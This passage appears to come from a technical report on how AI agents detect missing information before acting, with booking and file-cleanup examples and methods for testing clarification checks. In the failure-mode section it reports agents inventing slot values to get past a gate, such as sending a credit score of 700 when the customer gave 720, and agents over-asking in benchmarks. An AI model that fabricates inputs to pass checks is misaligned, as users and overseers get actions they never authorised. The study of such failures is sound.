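| Turns | 5.87 | 1.78 | 1.64 |

In a separate study, 20 people took an average of 1,684 seconds per task with questions one at a time, 1,217 with a single table and 1,098 with Prism, so most of the time saved came from grouping the questions. They rated the three methods 7.3, 7.5 and 8.4 out of 10, so most of the improvement in ratings came with Prism's ordering of the questions. But participants seem to have used Prism first and the single table last, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

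### The flight, from request to purchase

On Monday 7 December 2026, the traveller writes "Book me a flight to Boston next Friday". Code marks searching as harmless and buying a non-refundable ticket as permanent. The model extracts Boston and two possible dates, and writes "unknown" for the trip type. Code adds Manchester as the departure city from the traveller's records and one passenger as the default, and labels both additions.

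In the second call, the model also receives the traveller's calendar. It reports that the traveller has a meeting in Manchester on the afternoon of the 11th and that the request includes no price limit or seat preference. The harness drops the seat preference from the list because the traveller can choose a seat after booking. It can search both Fridays, so it doesn't need to ask anything first.

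It then sends the results with one message: "I've searched from Manchester for one adult. Do you mean the 11th, when you have an afternoon meeting, or the 18th? And do you need a flight home?" The message contains two explicit assumptions and two independent questions.

| | After the request | After "The 18th, back on the 22nd" | After "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Boston (the traveller's words) | Boston | confirmed |
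| Departure date | 11 or 18 December | 18 December (the traveller's words) | confirmed |
| Trip type | unknown | return (from "back") | confirmed |
| Return date | not needed yet | 22 December (the traveller's words) | confirmed |
| Origin | Manchester (records) | Manchester (stated, not corrected) | confirmed |
| Passengers | 1 (default) | 1 (stated, not corrected) | confirmed |
| Price | no slot; the model raised it | £612 (search result) | confirmed |
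| Purchase gate | shut | shut | open |

The traveller didn't object to Manchester but may not have read that part, so the gate still blocks the purchase. The harness reads back the uncertain items first: "From Manchester, one adult, £612, non-refundable, out on the 18th and back on the 22nd. Shall I buy it?" Because this shows the price, the harness needn't ask for a maximum. The plain form needed two questions before its read-back and never mentioned the price.

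If the model had written 11 December, the source check would have accepted it, and the calendar meeting would have been the best chance to catch the mistake before the read-back.

### The shared drive, from request to archive

Suppose a user writes, "Clean up the old files on the shared drive." Code marks listing and reading files as harmless, moving them as reversible, and permanently deleting them as irreversible, and it withholds the delete tool. The model marks the action as unknown because the user hasn't said whether to delete, archive or reorganise the files.

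In this example with invented numbers, the checklist's lookups find 2,000 files that nobody has edited for two years. Other departments own 300 of them, retention rules protect 120 more, and documents or scripts link to another 80. That leaves 1,500 files, with 900 in "Projects 2019", 400 in "Misc" and 200 in "Templates".

The model then checks for things the list doesn't cover. It opens files with uninformative names and finds 14 signed contracts in "Misc", including scan0041.pdf. It also finds that last week's video recordings take up most of the drive, so archiving old files would free little space.

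| Gap | What finds it | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| What the cleaning is for | the model | asks first |
| Delete, archive or reorganise | the form | waits, since the aim may settle it |
| Which folders | the checklist | lists three and asks for approval |
| Meaning of "old" | the checklist | states an assumption |
| Owners, rules and links | the checklist | leaves out 500 files and says so |
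| Contracts in "Misc" | the model | leaves out 14 files and says so |
| A colleague on leave still needs "Projects 2019" | nothing | nothing |

The assistant's message begins, "Do you want to free up space or make things easier to find? Most of the space is last week's video." The assistant then explains that it took "old" to mean unedited for two years, lists the folders with the number of files in each, notes what it left out, and asks which folders it may move to an archive.

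The person replies, "Easier to find. Do Projects 2019 and Misc." Code records approval for those two paths and allows the agent to move files but not delete them. The agent moves 1,286 files and logs where each one was. The colleague on leave will come back to an empty folder. The procedure could not have prevented this mistake without information that nobody provided, but the log makes it easy to reverse.

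### How the procedure goes wrong

Blocking an action until a slot is full can lead a model to fill the slot with a value the user didn't give. Balaji and colleagues found that agents copied example values from a tool's description. In one case, a customer gave a credit score of 720 and the agent sent 700. Code control made this less common but didn't stop it. An agent may also keep retrying a blocked action. On one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, a gate repeatedly rejected the agent's calls, and the agent failed all five attempts because it never found a permitted plan. Code should therefore write the source labels itself and send the problem to a person after a second rejection.

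Checklists tend to grow, because people add an item after each mishap and nobody is blamed for keeping an old one. If each item wrongly stops 2% of complete requests, independently of the others, ten items stop 18% of them and thirty stop 45%. Reddy and colleagues show how to audit such a list. Of their five candidate gates, the one for cancellations made 161 blocks, all correct, but the one for baggage made 42, of which 40 were wrong. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, while removing any of the others raised it slightly, though chance could explain such small changes.

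Developers shouldn't decide which items to keep by success alone, since one of those other gates correctly blocked nine forbidden changes to passenger numbers. Items also go out of date. Ashkenazi and colleagues warn that a gate stops matching its procedure unless developers change and test the two together.

People may also stop reading the questions, just as the hospital doctors stopped reading their alerts and typed "Gjgfh". In Prism's user study, ratings for two of the rival systems fell between the fourth and sixth turns. In about 1% of MAC's conversations, the agent kept asking and the simulated user kept giving the same reply. Limiting the number of questions helps, provided that reaching the limit doesn't let an incomplete request through the gate. Murzaku and colleagues also tried answering first and mentioning the other interpretation at the end, which suits a question about a product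 but not a purchase.

If nobody replies, the harness should do only the part of the job that it can undo. It should be nearly as cautious if someone answers "yes" two seconds after being shown a list of 1,286 filenames, because they can't have read it. The person might read a shorter question that asks about two folders and gives a few examples from each.

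## Testing a check before relying on it

Published detection and false-stop rates may not hold for an organisation's own work. A developer can measure the rates directly, but only on requests where somebody already knows what, if anything, is missing.

### Removing one item at a time

Such requests are easiest to make from complete ones.

1. Collect requests that contain enough to proceed, and confirm that the agent can do each job.
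2. Copy a request and remove one item.
3. Run the agent on the copy several times without letting it ask. See whether the result changes, and whether the change is one that this missing item would cause.
4. Supply the item as a reply, and confirm that the agent succeeds again.
5. Keep the complete version in the test, to measure false stops.

The first step separates missing information from plain difficulty. *DRIFT-BENCH* by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keeps a task only if at least two of three models can complete it with full information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) applies the third and fourth steps strictly. Its reference models must pass a shortened task at most 5% of the time without answers, and at least one must pass it close to 90% of the time with them.

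Suppose the complete request is "Book me a flight from Manchester to Boston on Friday 18 December, back on the 22nd, for one adult, up to £700." These are invented results for ten runs of each shortened version.

| Change | What the agent does | How to use the version |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "from Manchester" | Always books from Manchester, the home airport in the records | Harmless, so a question is a false stop |
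| Remove "back on the 22nd" | Always books one way | Real gap |
| Replace the date with "next Friday" | Books the 11th six times and the 18th four times | Real gap |
| Remove "for one adult" | Always books one seat | Harmless here; add requests for two people |
| Remove "up to £700" | Always pays £612 | Harmless at this fare; repeat with a fare of £900 |

The last two rows show that removing a value from a request can look harmless because the agent would guess it correctly anyway. The test therefore needs some travellers who want something unusual, in roughly the same proportion as among real travellers.

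Pu and colleagues used three runs to label each deletion, which is too few for a firm label. An agent that guesses right 30% of the time will fail all three runs about a third of the time, and the gap will then look impossible to guess. One that guesses right 80% of the time will succeed in all three about half the time, and the gap will then look harmless.

### Why the test needs complete requests

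A test should include complete versions of the requests as well as versions with gaps. Otherwise, a check that flags every request as incomplete would get a perfect score.

LHAW, the procedure that Pu and colleagues built, shows how much a test can reveal without complete requests and where it falls short. A language model divides a long task into segments and gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. *Criticality* is how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and *guessability* is how easily an agent could recover the value. The priority for removal is

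criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, while an input file that the agent could find by listing a folder might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The model then deletes the segment or replaces it with something vaguer. On the office tasks, deletion produced 146 versions that agents always failed, and vague wording produced 173. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents guess confidently when they read a phrase such as "the file", but more easily notice when the detail is missing entirely.

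The final set has 285 shortened tasks. The first three columns below cover 100 tasks that use outside tools, with a task counted as successful if at least one of three attempts succeeded. For the last two columns, a model judged whether the agent had asked too much or too little, using only trials in which the agent asked something.

| | Success without questions | Success with questions | Trials with a question | Asked too much | Asked too little |
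|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% | 22% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% (or 77%) | 63% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% | 8% | 31% |

The paper gives two figures for Gemini 3 Pro. These models are about a year old, but the pattern is still useful. GPT-5.2 asked in almost every trial but gained the same 32 points as Sonnet 4.5, which asked far less. The last column makes agents that don't ask look better than they are. Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything on the programming tasks, so none of those trials could count as asking too little.

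The agents' instructions warned them that the task "may be missing critical information", and the paper doesn't report how often they asked questions about the original tasks, which had nothing removed. The closest substitute is how often they asked after harmless deletions, where they could work out the missing information. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of trials with critical deletions and 58% of trials with harmless ones. When its instructions made it plan first, it asked in 77% and 88%, respectively. There were only 15 harmless deletions, so chance may explain why the planning version asked more often after those than after critical ones, but a high asking rate wasn't evidence that the agent had noticed a gap that mattered.

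The wording of the instructions also changed the results. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when they told it that the user was busy. A developer should therefore settle the prompt before testing and test again if the prompt changes.

Counting useless questions helps, but a test still needs complete requests. Trinh and colleagues combine the share of gaps an agent resolves with the share of its questions that address a gap, so an agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%. But each of their tasks has three to five gaps, so none tests whether an agent refrains from asking when nothing is missing. *CLEAT* (2026), a paper on training agents to ask, reports an 85.6% asking rate on vague requests and 84.0% accuracy across vague and complete ones. Other methods in its comparison had similar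 asking rates but quite different accuracy.

A question about an incomplete request is not always about the missing information. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents that operate computers asked 609 questions, of which 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% concerned something the user had already said. A test that counted every question as a detection would have overstated how often the agents detected an omission.

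### Decoys in Ask2Decide

An agent can find the important gaps by asking about everything. *From Questions to Decisions* introduces Ask2Decide, which pairs important missing facts with decoys to test whether agents can tell them apart. Its 43 tasks involve planning routes, staff rosters and the like. The operator, a person or simulated user, holds the missing facts.

In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but leaves the best plan unchanged. A solver establishes this by calculating the *regret* of not knowing a fact:

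regret = min<sub>plans</sub> max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. The formula picks the plan with the lowest loss in its worse case. The regret is 0 if the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds.

The table shows the share of facts that four models learned before submitting their first plan. The right-hand columns cover the 17 larger tasks for which the researchers reported this breakdown.

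| | Facts that mattered | Decoys | Facts that mattered, larger tasks | Decoys, larger tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | – | – |

The first three models had only a slight preference for facts that mattered, and it disappeared on the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions. When facts were missing, 58% to 98% of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had every fact from the start.

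Removing one item at a time also has a weakness, which the regrets illustrate. For an agent that knows only the records, the regret of not knowing vehicle 1's deadline is 0.353, but it falls to 0.007 once the agent knows all the other facts. For the 25-minute limit on each ride, the regret instead rises from zero to 0.141. Removing one item from an otherwise complete request measures only the regret when all the other facts are known. Since people often leave out several things at once, some test requests should also omit several.

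### Simulated users are too helpful

Most of these tests use a language model to play the user, because people are slow and expensive. Ask2Decide measured the difference this makes by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user withheld the fact in only 7% of its replies to a wrong plan.

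If a simulated user volunteers the correction, the agent gets a fact it never asked for, produces a good final plan, and is scored as handling incomplete requests well. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner, 48.5% of first plans were impossible with the simulated user and 32.9% with people. For final plans, the rates were 6.1% and 7.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers therefore score the first plan, which the agent makes before any feedback. They also built a simulated user from the human replies, which withheld the fact 48% of the time.

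The participants had the missing facts on the screen. Real users have to remember the facts, so they may leave out even more.

The same problem affects customer-service tests. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the place of simulated users on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who tended to give more information at the start and push back less. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users overestimated an agent's success on moderately hard tasks and underestimated it on the hardest. Changing which model played the user also moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer therefore can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount.

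Simulated users could bias a comparison between a form and a model. If the simulated user answers "Is there anything else I should know?" by reciting every missing fact, a model that asks vague questions will look as good as a form that asks for the return date. Ask2Decide prevents this by having the operator answer only questions about a specific object. The simulated user also needs a fixed list of facts. In PersonaCUABench, 78% of the simulated answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task.

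Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### How many requests and how many runs

A check that misses nothing in a short test may still miss a good deal in use. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent requests with a gap is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

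*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

| Requests with a gap, none missed | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Medical researchers use the approximation, called the rule of three, when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. That applies here too, because a gap that nobody labelled can't be counted as a miss. The figures use 95% confidence, but *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes a formula that allows other levels. At 99% confidence, the miss rate could still be as high as 7.4% after 60 requests without a miss. The same arithmetic applies to false stops on complete requests.

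Comparing two checks can take many more requests than testing one. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing detection rates of 60% and 80%, a developer needs about 80 incomplete requests for each check. Distinguishing 80% from 85% takes about 900 each. Giving both checks the same requests can reduce these numbers, particularly if they tend to miss the same gaps.

Testing a language model also takes several runs on each request, because its results vary, as they did in the requirements reviews. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their programming agents ten times on 500 tasks. Depending on the agent, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. A three-point improvement between two single runs may therefore be due to chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results*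 (2026) estimates that telling coding agents apart on its task would take far more than ten runs of each, roughly 39 to 113.

Running one request sixty times still tests only one request, but it can show whether the model misses the same gaps each time. Suppose a model catches 80% of gaps on average. It might catch the same 80% every time and never catch the rest, or it might have an 80% chance of catching each gap on any run. In the first case, a second run would catch nothing new, and the developer should add a slot or a checklist item for whatever the model keeps missing. In the second, two independent runs would together catch 96% of gaps on average.

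### Gaps from real failures

Testing a check by deleting details from requests introduces a bias that more requests or runs can't remove. Deleting values from tool calls, as in ClarifyBench, favours a check that goes through the tool's schema. If a model chooses what to delete, a check that uses the same model may have a similar advantage, because it is likely to notice when details it rates as important are missing. A deletion test also leaves out anything the request's author never mentioned, such as the colleague on leave who needs a folder.

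Software testers have the same difficulty when they plant faults in a program to see whether their tests catch them. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites evidence that carefully chosen planted faults are a good indicator of how well tests detect real ones, but also cites a later study that cast doubt on this. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that the usual methods may plant too many simple faults and too few harder ones.

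*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared software problem reports that a model had shortened with reports that were naturally unclear. The natural ones contained more code, error messages, links and half-finished sentences. But the experiments used only shortened reports, because nobody had written verified complete versions of the natural ones.

An organisation can often build test pairs from its own records by matching an incomplete request with a complete version. Messages such as "No, I meant the 18th", actions that someone undid, and complaints can reveal what a request left out. The developer adds the missing fact to the original request, then confirms that the agent succeeds with the new version. This takes longer than deleting a phrase from a complete request, and it covers only failures that somebody noticed. A sensible test uses both methods and reports their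 results separately.

### A trial of form against model

None of the published tests compares an ordinary form with a model's judgement on the same matched requests. A trial that did so would need five arms, all using the same language model.

| Arm | How it finds gaps |
|---|---|
| No check | It doesn't; the agent guesses |
| Form | The model fills the slots or writes "unknown", and code asks about every required slot that is still empty |
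| Model | The model lists anything unclear |
| Model with schema | The model does the same with the schema in its input |
| Form and model | The form runs first, then the model looks for anything else |

The people who write the form shouldn't see the test requests or choose which details to delete from them. The test set should include gaps the form has a field for, gaps it has no field for, real failures, harmless omissions, and complete versions of the same requests. Every method being compared should have the same records and the same limit on questions. Access to records matters because many gaps appear only once work begins. In one of Trinh and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it could only read the task.

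The first stage doesn't need users. Each arm processes every request five times, and reviewers who don't know which arm produced a question judge whether it addresses the gap. This gives the detection and false-stop rates. Huang and colleagues count only an explicit request for information or permission as asking. This rule is worth copying because an agent can stop without asking anything.

In the second stage, people bring or receive tasks and the researchers randomly assign them to an arm. The researchers measure how long people spend answering, whether their answers fill the gap, and whether the result is right. They should also record whether each wrong guess was a silent or a stated assumption, using Wen and colleagues' categories.

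Questions may also affect how carefully people read the result. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people agreed with 66% of faulty answers when the model had asked clarifying questions, compared with 57% when it hadn't. They also reported the errors less often (30% versus 38%). Each gap is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it. The trial should still include a few planted errors to see who notices them.

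The researchers should fix the cost weights before they see any results. With *g* for the share of requests that have a gap, *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-stop rate, and *c*, *r* and *L* for the burden of a question, the chance that an answer repairs the gap and the average loss from an unrepaired one, the expected loss per request is

*g*[(1 − *d*)*L* + *d*(*c* + (1 − *r*)*L*)] + (1 − *g*)*fc*

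The time people spend answering gives *c*, and the organisation's own records give *g*. Each organisation has its own *L*, so the most useful result would be the value at which two arms break even. If every answer repairs the gap, and the model has both higher rates, this is

*L* = *c*[1 + (*f*<sub>model</sub> − *f*<sub>form</sub>)(1 − *g*) / ((*d*<sub>model</sub> − *d*<sub>form</sub>)*g*)]

In the earlier invented example, the model's detection rate was 20 points higher than the form's, and the break-even loss was 6. If the trial showed only that the difference was between 14 and 26 points, the break-even loss would be between about 5 and 8. An organisation that loses 2 from a missed gap could choose the form with some confidence, and one that loses 20 could rule the form out. One that loses 6 would need a larger trial, because 6 falls within that range.

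If the form and the model with the schema find gaps that have a slot equally well, the form's advantage in finding gaps comes from its list of slots. A developer could get that advantage by pasting the schema into a prompt, but would still need code to block the action.
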